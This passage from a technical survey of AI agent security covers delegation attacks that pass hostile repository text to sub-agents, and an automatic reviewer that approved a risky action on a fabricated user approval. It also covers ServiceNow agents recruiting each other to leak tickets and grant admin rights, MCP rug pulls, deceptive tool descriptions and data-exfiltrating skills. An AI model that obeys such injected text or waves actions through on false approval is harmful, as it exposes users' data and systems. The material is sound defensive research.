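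The researchers then turned on automatic permission review, in which a separate model judges each proposed action using the conversation record. The reviewer rated the action as high risk but allowed it on the grounds that the user had explicitly approved it. In fact, the user had not approved it, and the claim of approval came from the attacker's file through the main agent. Since the reviewer helps decide which calls run, the mislabelled text enlarged the set of permitted actions in this case.

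The sub-agent's reason for complying is less clear. It started with a fresh context and hadn't seen the server's code or the file that proposed starting the server, so missing information may have influenced its decision as much as the user label did. Giving a sub-agent the same short task labelled as a tool result could separate these causes, but He and colleagues don't report such a test. The evidence about the reviewer is stronger because the reviewer recognized the danger and gave the user's approval as its reason.

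### Results on six harnesses

In the main experiment, the researchers asked coding agents to set up and start a harmless to-do application. The attacker controlled files in the application's repository but not the user's request, the harness, the models or any permission setting. The thirteen attack objectives included stealing a credential, deleting a database and opening remote access to the machine. The harmful code was in plain text so that a model could recognize it.

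As a baseline, the researchers tried three existing attacks that leave the hostile text at the tool level. They then tried delegation, allowing up to ten attempts per objective. They tested the three harnesses that offer automatic review both with and without it.

| Harness and model | Objectives achieved by the best baseline attack, without review | Delegation attempts that succeeded, without review | Delegation attempts that succeeded, with review |
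|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 31.7% | 37.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 61.7% | Not available |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 61.7% | 59.1% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 64.9% | Not available |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 72.5% | Not available |

The delegation attack achieved all thirteen objectives on every harness, with and without review, whereas the baseline attacks achieved none under review. But an objective counts as achieved if the attack worked at least once in ten attempts, so the percentages in the table better indicate how reliable each attack was.

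Claude Code resisted most, mainly because its main agent often declined to delegate. The averages in the paper imply 41 attempts without review. The main agent delegated the harmful task in 13 of them, and all 13 succeeded. Because Claude Code treated direct instructions to delegate as suspicious, the researchers had to use a subtler approach, putting general advice about delegation in a separate file. Its results are therefore not fully comparable with those of the other harnesses.

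Attacks that reached the sub-agent succeeded 97.3% of the time on average across the nine configurations. In one run, a Claude Code sub-agent deleted the application's database, then warned the user about the deletion and asked whether it was intended.

### Planted sub-agents and stored tasks

In the same study, He and colleagues showed how text can reach the system level through a weakness much like the self-edited settings file. They used delegation to run a script that replaced a sub-agent's definition and changed the project's instructions. After a restart, the harness loaded the new files as trusted configuration. The installation succeeded in 46.2% of trials on Claude Code with review, and in 76.9% to 100% of trials on the other harnesses. When the user later asked to start the to-do application, the main agent gave the job to the planted sub-agent, which added harmful behaviour to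 the application.

The attack's success depended heavily on the wording of the planted definition. When the definition spelled out the harmful code, the attack succeeded in 55 of 117 combinations of objective and configuration, and in none of the 26 on Claude Code. When it referred to a separate script and limited the number of steps the model could take, the attack succeeded in all 117. The model usually didn't open the script, so this result doesn't show that models will knowingly do harm because an instruction is at the system level, though the 55 successes with visible code suggest that some will.

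On Claude Code with review, 13 of 17 attempts succeeded after installation. If the two stages are independent, a single attempt would succeed at both about 35% of the time. That rate might be enough for an attacker who can plant files in many repositories.

Stored goals in Codex and scheduled tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code also worked, each achieving all thirteen objectives. Only the scheduled tasks in Codex and Qwen Code ran with a reviewer. The researchers tested the other two without one because Claude Code omits scheduled text from what its reviewer sees, and Codex removes a goal's text before later reviews. Whether a reviewer would have approved those actions is unknown. The reviewer would have seen neither the false evidence of approval nor any explanation of why the agent was acting. The paper describes the route through skills but doesn't test it.

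He and colleagues don't report any vendor responses or test a defence. They blame the loss of *provenance*, the record of where text came from. A harness could preserve it by marking a delegated task as coming from another agent, and by accepting approval only from messages that a person typed. OpenAI similarly advises companies that deploy agents not to let untrusted content authorize consequential actions by itself.

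Tracking provenance is difficult because the main agent writes the delegated task in its own words after reading both Mira's request and the stranger's file. None of the three levels covers text written by a model. If the harness gave the task the lowest level of anything the main agent had read, the sub-agent would have reason to ignore most legitimate work. A compromise would let the sub-agent follow the task without letting the reviewer treat the task as approval. Some harnesses also block one route of attack entirely. In Qwen Code, for example, only the user can create a persistent goal, so hostile text can't get the agent to store one.

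### What a sub-agent inherits

A sub-agent also needs permission to act, and the simplest way to provide it is to pass on everything, as Claude Code can do with its permission mode. Similarly, AI agents in ServiceNow's software for support desks and other office workflows receive every role of the user who starts them, unless an administrator turns on role masking. ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* warns that inheriting every role may increase the risk of privilege escalation and accidental data exposure.

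ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* describes masking, which gives an agent only those of the user's roles that are on an approved list. An administrator can apply a mask to a workflow, to each agent in it and to each agent's tools. With masks at all three levels, a tool runs with only those of the user's roles that are on all three lists.

Suppose an administrator can read and edit tickets, manage user accounts and approve payments. The workflow's list excludes payments, the agent's list also excludes user accounts, and the tool's list contains only reading, so the tool can only read tickets. Each step can only remove roles, so no sub-agent can end up with more roles than the person at the start of the chain.

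That guarantee requires every component to run under the identity of whoever invoked it. ServiceNow also offers an "AI user", a fixed account with its own roles. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* gives the example of a task that needs higher privileges than the person requesting it has. Role masking doesn't apply to such an account, so an employee with few rights can start an agent that has many. The owner may want this for a narrow task, but it also creates the conditions for a confused deputy.

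An agent's enlarged permissions can also carry over to the agents it calls. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains that each component checks the identity under which the previous one ran. If an employee starts an agent that runs as an AI user with broad permissions, and that agent calls a second one, the second agent checks the AI user rather than the employee, so a rule that would have blocked the employee might not block the call.

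### Agents that recruited one another in ServiceNow

In 2025, AppOmni, which sells security products for online business software, disclosed how this kind of inheritance could combine with agents' ability to find one another. Its researcher Aaron Costello studied Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI product, where an agent that couldn't finish a task alone could recruit another, even if nobody had put the two in the same workflow.

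Three defaults made this possible: the available language models supported discovering other agents, agents published to the same channel automatically joined the same team, and publishing an agent made it discoverable. Many users didn't realize that their agents were connected.

Costello set up two agents that only an administrator could use. One categorized support tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. He also created a user who could submit tickets but couldn't read other people's, and this user submitted a ticket with hostile instructions in its description. When the administrator asked the first agent to handle the ticket, it called the second, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the user's own. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

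This was horizontal escalation, since the user obtained another person's data. The agents ran with the administrator's rights, so the user gained authority in Miller and Shapiro's sense without any change to anyone's recorded permissions. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give the malicious user the administrator role. This was vertical escalation, and it changed the user's recorded permissions, so the user could then act as an administrator without an agent's help.

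According to AppOmni, ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. That reply is defensible insofar as an administrator could have blocked the attack with existing settings. Under the definition used for the Paperclip cases, this was a misconfiguration, although most of it came from defaults the customer had not changed. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products, lists the finding as risk research rather than an incident. AppOmni showed that the attack was possible but gave no evidence that anyone else had carried it out.

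AppOmni recommends dividing agents into small teams and running powerful tools in supervised mode, in which a person approves each action. The attack worked only with tools that could run without approval. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* lists a setting, off by default, that makes supervised tools run autonomously. AppOmni also recommends its own monitoring product, announced in November 2025 (AppOmni, 2025), but the other measures don't require it.

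Role masking would probably have helped with only half of the problem. A mask without the right to manage accounts would stop the agent from creating a new administrator. But both agents needed access to tickets for their normal work, so a mask suited to that work could still let an agent copy a confidential ticket into another ticket. ServiceNow's newer rule of refusing access by default wouldn't have helped, because it limits who can start an agent, and here the administrator started it. The rule is also automatic only for new installations, so existing customers have to opt in.

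### Two agents and a message channel

The ServiceNow agents had more authority together than either had alone. As a smaller example, suppose one agent at Mira's firm can read her mail and another can use the internet, but neither can do both.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, provides a way to analyse such arrangements before anyone runs the agents. He draws each agent as a point and possible influence as an arrow. An agent's *effective autonomy* is the set of actions assigned to it or to any agent it can reach by following the arrows. In symbols, if *A(V)* is the set of actions assigned to agent *V*, then

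*E(U)* = the union of *A(V)* over every agent *V* that *U* can reach, including *U* itself.

Here *A*(mail agent) = {read Mira's mail} and *A*(internet agent) = {send data to a website}. The table shows what happens when the firm adds a message channel, assuming that each agent carries out any request it receives in a message and that no other connection exists.

| Channel | *E*(mail agent) | *E*(internet agent) | Can Mira's mail reach a website? |
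|---|---|---|---|
| None | Read | Send | No |
| Messages in both directions | Read, send | Read, send | Yes |
| Messages only from the mail agent | Read, send | Send | Yes |
| Messages only from the internet agent | Read | Read, send | No |

If the agents can send messages in both directions, instructions on a hostile web page could cause the internet agent to request Mira's invoices from the mail agent and post them. Neither agent has a new permission, so reviewing each agent's permissions separately would give the same result before and after the firm added the channel.

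The last row shows why effective autonomy is a cautious estimate. The internet agent can cause the mail agent to read a message, so its set contains both actions. But it never receives the text, so it can't send the text anywhere. Parisel treats any direct communication between agents as two-way rather than relying on such one-way channels, because a reply, a returned file or a tool's output can carry influence back. That seems sensible for sub-agents, which normally return a result to their parent.

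### Least autonomy and collusion

Parisel argues that least privilege isn't enough for systems with several agents, and proposes a further principle of *least autonomy*. A security engineer applies it by checking that no agent's effective autonomy includes actions that are too far apart, that the owner has explicitly authorized every arrow, and that no two agents meet the test for *collusion*.

Collusion here is a property of the system's design and doesn't require the agents to plan anything. It exists when an agent that approves access can also influence the agent that receives it, or when an agent requesting access can influence the one that decides. It also exists when connected agents can reach two areas that policy requires the firm to keep separate, such as payments and software releases.

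The analysis doesn't draw an arrow for every connection. It first places the firm's resources in a tree of divisions and departments. The distance between two resources is

*d* = *F* × 2<sup>−(2*D*+1)</sup>,

where *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, counting the whole firm as 0, and *F* is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. Two agents that communicate get an arrow only if the greatest distance between their actions reaches a threshold, *θ*. They also get one if one agent writes something the other reads and the corresponding distance is large enough.

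With *F* = 1.75 and *θ* = 0.21875, the values in Parisel's example, whether the agents get arrows depends on where Mira's mail is placed. If the mail and the internet connection have only the whole firm in common, the distance is 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875, which is above *θ*, so the agents get arrows. If both are in the same department, at depth 2, the distance is 1.75 × 1/32, or about 0.055, which is below *θ*. The agents then get no arrows, and each one's effective autonomy contains only its own action, even though the mail could leave the firm just as easily.

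Parisel's example has ten agents in a fictional company, connected by shared queues instead of direct messages. The analysis draws four arrows and finds two collusion pairs. In one pair, an agent seeking a release writes the evidence that the other agent reads before deciding whether to permit it. All four agents in these pairs stay within their individual limits, so checking each agent alone would have missed the problem. Another agent exceeds its limit without any connections.

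These findings are sensitive to the threshold, *θ*. Three of the four arrows have a value of exactly 0.21875, equal to *θ*, and both collusion findings depend on them. Raising *θ* to 0.22 would remove both findings without changing anything about the agents. Parisel calls the threshold a policy decision and recommends that firms document their reasons for it. He also proves that lowering it can't remove a collusion finding, so a cautious engineer could repeat the analysis with lower values to see whether more findings appear.

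The example shows how the calculation works, but doesn't test whether the calculation finds real vulnerabilities or how many false alarms it raises. The analysis assumes that the engineer has listed every action, connection and approval relationship correctly. It doesn't account for timing or the order of actions, and it gives no distance between reading a resource and deleting it.

It would probably miss the copied ticket if applied to ServiceNow. Both agents worked with support tickets, which an engineer would naturally put in one place in the tree, so the distance between the agents' actions would be zero or very small. The agent that made a user an administrator would be easier to catch if the engineer had put account roles and tickets in different branches.

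## Tool sets assembled while the agent runs

Parisel's analysis requires an engineer to list every action each agent can take. This is difficult if the list changes during a session. Mira's assistant might start the morning with mail and calendar tools, gain a travel-booking tool at ten when the firm connects a new server, and load instructions for expense reports at eleven.

An agent has a *dynamically constructed action set* if the actions shown to the model (the exposed set) or the actions the harness permits (the permitted set) can change between one model request and the next. Either set can change without the other.

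| Event during a session | Exposed set | Permitted set |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant searches a catalogue and loads the description of a booking tool it was already allowed to use | Grows | Unchanged |
| Mira gives a lasting approval for a command | Unchanged | Grows |
| The firm connects a new server, and an existing rule allows every tool from any server | Grows | Grows |
| The harness hides the mail tool while the assistant drafts a report, but would still execute a call to it | Shrinks | Unchanged |
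| The booking company changes the program behind a tool but keeps its name and description | Unchanged | Unchanged |

When the booking company changes its program, the assistant can still make the same calls as before, but they may have different effects. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, its permissions are the same but its authority has changed. An owner who compared the tool lists from before and after the change would find no difference.

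### From fixed lists to lists rebuilt for every request

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, using one version of each from early 2026. Several were changing quickly, so the table may not match the current versions. Claude Code isn't included because Anthropic hadn't published its source code.

| When the tool list can change | Agents | What determines the list |
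|---|---|---|
| Never after the start | Aider, Agentless, mini-swe-agent, DARS-Agent, Moatless Tools | The program itself; Aider's model has no tools at all |
| Between sessions or attempts | SWE-agent, OpenHands | Configuration files that select groups of tools |
| Between phases of a task | AutoCodeRover, Prometheus | The current phase, such as searching, editing or testing |
| When a connected source changes | Cline, Gemini CLI, OpenCode | MCP servers, plugins, or a separate program that outputs tool descriptions |
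| At every model request | Codex CLI | Everything connected at that moment, including servers that have changed since the last request |

A tool list that changes during a run can be very restrictive. Prometheus gives the model five file tools when it edits files, and only a tool for running commands when it checks a fix. AutoCodeRover has eight read-only tools for searching code and offers none while the model writes the patch. The tool list in mini-swe-agent never changes and contains only one tool, but that tool runs any shell command. Its action space is therefore far larger than AutoCodeRover's, even though it has fewer tools.

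Codex CLI also gives the model a tool to search for other tools among the connected applications, which enlarges the exposed set. Another tool lets the model request more access than its sandbox allows. If the request succeeds, the permitted set grows mid-session, even though the tool list may not change.

### How a new tool reaches the model through MCP

Suppose the firm has connected Mira's assistant to a booking company's MCP server, and the company adds a tool for reserving hotels. The harness contains an MCP *client*, which handles the connection to that server. The new tool becomes usable as follows:

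1. The server sends the client a notice that its tool list has changed.
2. The client requests the new list. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description and a schema of the arguments.
3. The harness adds the hotel tool's description to the model's input.
4. The model requests a hotel reservation.
5. The harness checks the call and, if it passes, sends it to the server. The server runs the tool and returns the result.

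A person could approve the new description when it arrives, the first use of the tool, or every call to it. Only approval before the third step keeps a hostile description out of the model's input. An approval prompt before the call can stop the hotel reservation, but the description may already have influenced how the model uses Mira's mail tool.

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) reports that under the March 2025 version of MCP, a client might ask for approval when a user first encountered a tool or when the tool needed special permissions, but a changed definition didn't trigger a new request. MCP has changed since then, so this may not hold for the specification as of October 2026. More recent papers report related gaps. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found no mandatory cryptographic check of a server's identity or content. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026)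 reports that the protocol doesn't notify an installed client when a server's registered address moves to a different host.

Products may also update their tool lists without waiting for a notice. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, tested Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline. The programs fetched new tool descriptions when, for example, they restarted or their configuration changed, and accepted them without validation. A user could therefore approve one description, restart the program and then work with a different one without seeing a prompt.

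The model also sometimes requested a tool that had been removed, because it found the tool's name in the history when a user reopened an old conversation. None of the four programs checked whether the tool was still on the current list. They attempted the call, and it failed because the tool no longer existed. A harness can avoid this by checking every call against the current list before sending it. The same check would enforce a phase limit that otherwise only hides tools from the model.

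### Search, skills and generated code

Tool search lets an agent work with hundreds of tools without putting every description in the model's input. The harness keeps a catalogue, the model enters a query, and the harness adds the matching descriptions to the input. The search doesn't have to change any permissions. If the harness already permits every tool in the catalogue, the model can start using a powerful tool it hasn't seen yet just by entering a query that matches it.

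A skill adds a procedure for the agent to follow. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent usually loads a skill in stages. It first reads a short description of each skill and picks one that fits the request, then reads that skill's instruction file, and finally runs any scripts it needs. A skill may add nothing to the tool list, because its instructions use tools the agent already has and its scripts run from the command line. The permitted set can therefore stay the same while the model becomes much more likely to make certain calls. Harnesses may also give some of a skill's text more weight than a tool result, as He and colleagues found.

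An agent with a command line can also write a program and run it. The harness may detect only one permitted command, even if the program opens a hundred files and contacts several websites. Rules for the agent's file tools don't cover the program.

Generated code could also become a permanent tool. OpenCode loads custom tools from configuration folders, and Gemini CLI can run a separate program to find out which tools exist. If an agent can edit the folder or the program, it can presumably give itself a new tool that the harness will offer in later sessions. The owner can prevent this, as with permission rules, by keeping those files where the agent can't write.

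### Definitions and endpoints that change after approval

In a *rug pull*, a tool behaves well until the user approves it and then becomes harmful. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool that a user allows to access the internet and change the desktop picture. Weeks later, the provider alters the tool to also search the user's documents for financial files and upload them. The tool's name and version number stay the same, so the user doesn't get a new request for approval.

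An attacker can take over a server that an honest provider set up. In mid-2025 Li and Gao collected records of 67,057 servers from six registries, which are directories where users find MCP servers. Most of the code was hosted on GitHub. Some owners had deleted their GitHub accounts, and 212 of the dead links pointed to account names that anyone could register again. A further 304 servers were vulnerable because the owner had renamed an account and the old name was free to claim. If an attacker claimed one of these names, the registry's existing listing would send users to the attacker's code. Five server owners had also published a working GitHub credential in their setup examples. These figures count opportunities for a takeover rather than actual takeovers.

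For a server that runs on the user's own computer, much of the problem comes from automatic updates. A common way of starting such a server fetches the latest version each time, but the user can choose a fixed version instead. The user can't do this with a remote server because the provider controls the program.

Bhatt and colleagues propose an extension to MCP called the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), which would let a client detect changed definitions:

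1. The provider writes a definition that includes the tool's description, arguments, version number and required permissions, and signs it with a private cryptographic key.
2. The client uses the provider's public key to verify the signature, and rejects the tool if the signature is invalid.
3. The client compares the version number and a *hash* of the definition with those the user approved earlier. A hash is a short value computed from the text that almost certainly changes if the text does.
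4. If the version is newer, or the hash has changed under the same version number, the client asks the user again. The owner's policy decides what happens with an older version.
5. The client records the approved version, hash and permissions for the next comparison.

This would catch a rewritten description even if the provider kept the old version number, and it would stop an impostor who didn't have the provider's private key. But a signature only identifies the signer, and a provider who has turned hostile can sign a harmful definition. The user would then have to notice the danger in the new approval request.

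The wallpaper attack is harder to catch because the provider can change the program without changing the definition. Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding a hash of the tool's *API contract*, a formal description of the requests it accepts and the replies it gives. This would reveal a changed interface, but not new behaviour behind the same interface. A better defence would be a limit outside the tool. If the operating system blocks the wallpaper program from opening the documents folder, the altered program can't upload the files.

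Bhatt and colleagues wrote code to show that ETDI is feasible but report no measurements, so it's unknown how much delay the checks would add or how carefully users would read the requests.

### How often registered servers change

Kraishan used the complete public MCP registry from August 2026 to measure how much servers change. The registry listed 21,643 servers, 8,900 of which had more than one published version. He compared 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions and found 16,627 changes.

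The registry records each server's description, the software packages users can install, and the endpoints (internet addresses) of remote servers. The table shows the most common changes, and a server can appear in several rows.

| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Server description rewritten | 36.43% |
| Package added | 11.13% |
| Remote endpoint added | 10.38% |
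| Package removed | 9.44% |
| Remote endpoint removed | 6.58% |
| Remote endpoint moved to a different host | 4.16% |
| Instruction for running the package changed | 3.49% |

Of these servers, 51.09% changed at least one of the recorded fields. Kraishan sorts the changes into three classes. *Additive* changes, which offer something new alongside the old, occurred in 20.96% of servers. *Breaking* changes, which withdraw something, occurred in 15.67%. *Silent semantic* changes, which keep the identifiers but alter the meaning or destination, occurred in 40.58%.

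The figure for silent changes includes any server whose description changed, even if the owner only corrected a spelling mistake. Rewritten descriptions alone affected 36.43% of servers, so they account for most of the total.

The registry's 72,606 version records also contain no tool definitions, so the census can't show how often a tool's description, arguments or behaviour changed, and it would miss the wallpaper attack. A server may therefore have replaced all its tools without any recorded change, and a recorded change is not proof of an attack.

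In the census, Kraishan found 370 servers that kept their registered name but moved to a different host. This is the closest the census comes to detecting rug pulls, and Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine migrations. But an installed client cannot distinguish a migration from a takeover, and in either case the user's data could go to a host she never approved.

Kraishan also scanned the source code and found that servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding. He suggests that careless development causes both. Server type may also explain part of the association, because servers with a remote endpoint have an extra field that can change silently and had more high-severity findings than other servers. The scanner was unreliable for some types of weakness, and only 56% of a hand-checked sample of its findings were correct.

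Among the servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was less than a day, and the median gap between changed versions was one day. If tool definitions change as quickly, an ETDI client that requests approval for every change could train users to click without reading. Kraishan recommends asking for fresh consent when an endpoint moves to a new host, and showing users exactly what has changed between versions. He also wants the registry to record versions of tool definitions, which would make it possible to measure rug pulls directly.

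### Two tools with the same name

When several servers supply tools, two of them may offer a tool called "send email". A harness can distinguish the two tools by adding the server's name to each. Cursor added the names when it showed the tools to the model, but Li and Gao found that it ignored them when it called a tool. If the model chose "send email" from server B, and server A came earlier in the configuration file, Cursor called server A's tool instead.

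The model chose correctly here, so training it to choose better wouldn't have helped. An approval prompt would help only if it showed which server was about to receive the call. The harness should keep the server and tool names together until the call runs, or refuse to load two tools with conflicting names. Li and Gao tested Cursor in 2025 and reported the problem to the affected companies.

An attacker can also cause confusion on purpose. Bhatt and colleagues describe a hostile server that copies the name, description, arguments and claimed maker of a trusted document scanner. The user sees two identical entries, or the client merges them and keeps the wrong one. Signed definitions would let the client reject the copy, provided it can verify which public key belongs to the real company. That requires someone to maintain a trusted list of keys.

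### Descriptions written to win selection

The model chooses between tools mainly by reading descriptions that the tools' suppliers write. A booking company could call its tool the official or most reliable choice, and Bhatt and colleagues note that MCP had no way to check such claims. MCP Security Bench, a benchmark cited by Shen and colleagues, has measured attacks of this kind under the name "preference manipulation".

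If the attack works, the model sends Mira's travel plans to a company she wouldn't have chosen. Both booking tools are permitted, so a rule that checks only permissions allows the call. Tool search may also help the attacker, because a description that matches many queries can keep better tools out of the model's input.

An owner can prevent this by deciding in advance which supplier handles each function and exposing only that supplier's tool. Shen and colleagues also recommend filtering out instructions and other text that could bias the agent's choice, but advertising is difficult to filter because honest suppliers praise their products too.

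A description can also contain instructions unrelated to the tool's function. Li and Gao gave a simple calculator a description that directed the model to read a private file and pass its contents to the calculator's server. They ran this type of attack five times with each combination of program and model. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro misused the program's built-in tools every time. GPT-4o did so in one to four of the five runs, depending on the program. Gemini often identified the instructions as abnormal but followed them anyway. These were models from 2025, and five runs per combination are too few to measure success rates precisely.

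Another attack didn't require the model to call the hostile tool. The tool's description caused the model to change the recipient of an email, which the model then sent with a legitimate mail tool. Removing the hostile tool from the permitted set wouldn't have prevented this if its description had stayed in the model's input. The rule that lets Mira's assistant email only a meeting's attendees would have blocked the email, because it checks the recipient regardless of why the model chose it.

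Openly hostile tool descriptions seem to be rare in public registries. Kraishan found none when he scanned the code of 14,353 servers. But the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories it examined, so the result is weak evidence about the rest. It also looked for known patterns, so it would miss a description carefully worded to avoid them. Li and Gao found 18 servers with suspicious or vulnerable descriptions in a different, larger collection.

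### Skills that do more than the task requires

A skill that a user installs for one purpose may also contain instructions for another. Wu and colleagues found a skill called "deep-work" that is supposed to record periods of concentrated work and graph them. Its instructions also direct the agent to send the report, along with information about the user's computer and recent commands, to an outside Telegram account, although producing the graph requires none of this.

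Whether an action is excessive depends on the request. Sending a report to a colleague is fine if the user asked for it, but not if she asked for a summary on her own screen. Wu and colleagues therefore judge each action against a particular request. They consider sensitive actions such as reading private data, sending data out, running commands and making lasting changes. Such an action *a* is *over-privileged* for request *p* if

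*a* is outside the authority that *p* conveys, **or** the task in *p* can be completed without *a*.

The second condition is close to Ji and colleagues' needed set, which only an oracle knows. Wu and colleagues' tool, SkillScope, approximates the oracle by running the skill on a test request, then running it again with the suspicious action removed. A language model judges whether the second run still accomplished the task. The first condition depends only on what the request conveys, so like Ji and colleagues' definition, it can miss a case such as Jonas's request for salaries.

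SkillScope analysed 68,312 skills from public marketplaces. It found suspicious actions in 8,328 of them and confirmed at least one over-privileged action in 6,590, or 9.6% of the total. The over-privileged actions came from the instructions in 5,541 skills and from the scripts in 1,498, with some overlap, so a scanner that examined only code would miss most of the over-privileged skills.

In a test on 200 human-labelled skills, SkillScope caught 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100. That false alarm rate would have produced thousands of errors across the marketplaces, so the researchers' separate check of the marketplace results is more informative. They manually reviewed 300 flagged skills and estimated that 94.16% of all flags were correct.

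A skill counts toward the 9.6% even if only one unusual request makes it overstep. A language model wrote the test requests, and SkillScope selected those that would lead to the suspicious action, so the figure doesn't measure how often skills overstep in daily use. It also doesn't show that the skills' authors were malicious, since a careless author might add a step that sends every report to a shared server.

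SkillScope can also repair a skill by adding a condition that restricts the excessive action. For example, the revised instructions might allow the agent to send the report only if the user asks. On the labelled set, this reduced occurrences of over-privileged actions from 472 to 54, or by 88.56%, and the agent could still finish every legitimate task the researchers tested. In some of the remaining cases, the model overlooked the new condition among the other instructions.

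The model also decides whether the condition is met, so hostile text could still persuade it that Mira had asked to send the report. An owner who never wants reports to leave the firm needs a rule in the harness or the network as well.

### Attacks hidden in skill materials

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when an attacker has tampered with a skill or the files around it. In each of the 155 cases, the agent receives an ordinary request from one of 47 tasks. The hostile material may be in the skill's instructions, a helper script, a configuration file or stored memory. After the run, a program written for that case looks for evidence of a specific harmful result, such as leaked data in an output file.

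The table shows how often the attacks succeeded overall and in the 25 cases about exceeding authority. These cases include fake approvals, requests for credentials and unauthorized transactions.

| Harness and model | All 155 cases | Exceeding authority |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GLM-5.1 | 50.3% | 64.0% |
| Kimi Code CLI, Kimi-K2.5 | 49.7% | 72.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini-3-Flash | 48.4% | 68.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 52.0% |
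| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.7 | 34.2% | 48.0% |
| Codex, MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% | 32.0% |
| Claude Code, GLM-5.1 | 33.5% | 44.0% |
| Claude Code, Opus-4.6 | 15.5% | 16.0% |

GLM-5.1 was much more vulnerable in Codex than in Claude Code, but the choice of harness made almost no difference overall for MiniMax-M2.7. An owner therefore can't judge a combination of model and harness by testing the model in a different harness.

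These percentages come from attacks that researchers designed, so they don't measure how often skills cause harm in practice. They also don't isolate the effect of the skill, because many attacks depended on other files. When Jin and colleagues removed the supporting files from a sample of 60 cases, the success rate fell sharply where the attack needed those files and fell less in the other cases.

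Two defences were tested on the same sample. Giving Codex a set of trusted safety instructions reduced the number of successful attacks, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. Guardrails that checked Claude Code's tool calls while it ran blocked several risky calls without lowering the overall success rate.

The types of attack that worked may partly explain this. Across all nine combinations, attacks that relied on misleading examples, summaries or reference material succeeded 58.7% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for attacks that redirected how programs ran. A guardrail can recognize a dangerous command fairly easily, but if a poisoned example leads the agent to write false figures in a report, the only tool call may be an ordinary edit to a file the user asked it to edit.

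## Whether changing tool sets add risk

Examples of harmful tools don't show that change itself adds risk, because a hostile tool description or an over-privileged skill would also be dangerous in a tool set that never changed. If Mira's firm had installed a harmful booking tool on the first day, freezing the list would have kept it there.

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) claim in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* that "greater flexibility amplifies security risks". They describe agents along seven dimensions, including memory, actions and tools. The tool dimension runs from no tools, through a known set, to arbitrary tools. Moving toward arbitrary tools lets an agent do more for its user but also gives attackers more points of entry, such as third-party suppliers. They also expect a model's mistakes to do more harm when it selects tools during a task, because a wrong choice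 leads directly to a real action.

The claim that changing tool sets add risk rests on a literature review and an argument. Kim and colleagues reviewed 128 papers, including 51 on attack methods and 60 on defences, and worked out which design choices contribute to which risks. They didn't compare otherwise identical agents with fixed and changing tool sets, so their survey doesn't show how much risk the change adds. An agent with arbitrary tools also differs from one with known tools in several ways at once. It probably has more tools, from less familiar suppliers, and it selects them later. An agent that chooses two tools per step from 40 that its owner has vetted differs only in when it selects them.

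### The argument for added risk

A more exact version of the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone reviews a particular set of tools and approves it.
2. The set later changes.
3. People or text outside the reviewer's control can influence the change.
4. New tools combine with old ones to do things that neither could do alone.
5. The earlier approval therefore no longer limits what can happen.

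Many owners approve a rule rather than a particular set of tools. If the rule allows every tool from a connected server, it also covers any tool the server adds later, so the agent can gain tools without exceeding its approval. Such a rule doesn't limit the agent much. An owner who approves a catalogue of 40 tools sets a clearer limit. If the harness shows the model a few of them at a time, she has already approved every set the harness can build, provided she considered how the tools work together.

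Tool sets change in many products, as Rombaut's comparison of coding agents and Kraishan's registry census showed, but some agents keep the same list throughout. How much outsiders can influence a changing tool set depends on the design. When the coding agent Prometheus moves from editing to testing, its own program swaps the tools, so outsiders have little opportunity to interfere. When a booking company adds a hotel tool, the company decides what the tool does. Catalogue search falls between these two cases. Hostile text can affect the model's query, and therefore which tools appear, but it can't add a new tool to the catalogue.

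### How many combinations a new tool adds

A set of *n* tools contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 40 tools form 780 pairs. Adding one tool creates 40 more, one with each existing tool, for a total of 820. A reviewer who spent a minute on each pair would need 13 hours for the original set and another 40 minutes for the new tool. The number of groups of three grows faster, from 9,880 to 10,660.

The problem is smaller than these numbers suggest because most pairs are harmless. A unit converter and a calendar, for example, can do little together that they can't do separately. A pair becomes dangerous when one tool supplies something the other can use to cause harm, as with the agents that could read Mira's mail and send data to a website.

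Suppose five of the 40 tools can read private data and three others can send data to outsiders. Then 5 × 3 = 15 of the 780 pairs combine a tool that reads private data with one that can send it out. Adding a unit converter creates no more such pairs, but adding a fourth tool that sends data creates five. The reviewer can therefore label each tool by what it can do and check a new one against a short list. The reviewer will still miss any kind of harm that nobody thought to label, such as combining a tool that downloads files with one that runs them.

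### Dangerous combinations among real tools

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, looked for such combinations among 12,230 tools on 1,360 public MCP servers. They took the servers from two hosting platforms and an open-source list, and kept only those a user could run directly with one of two common launchers. They studied leaks that require three capabilities: bringing outside text into the model's input, reading private data, and sending data out.

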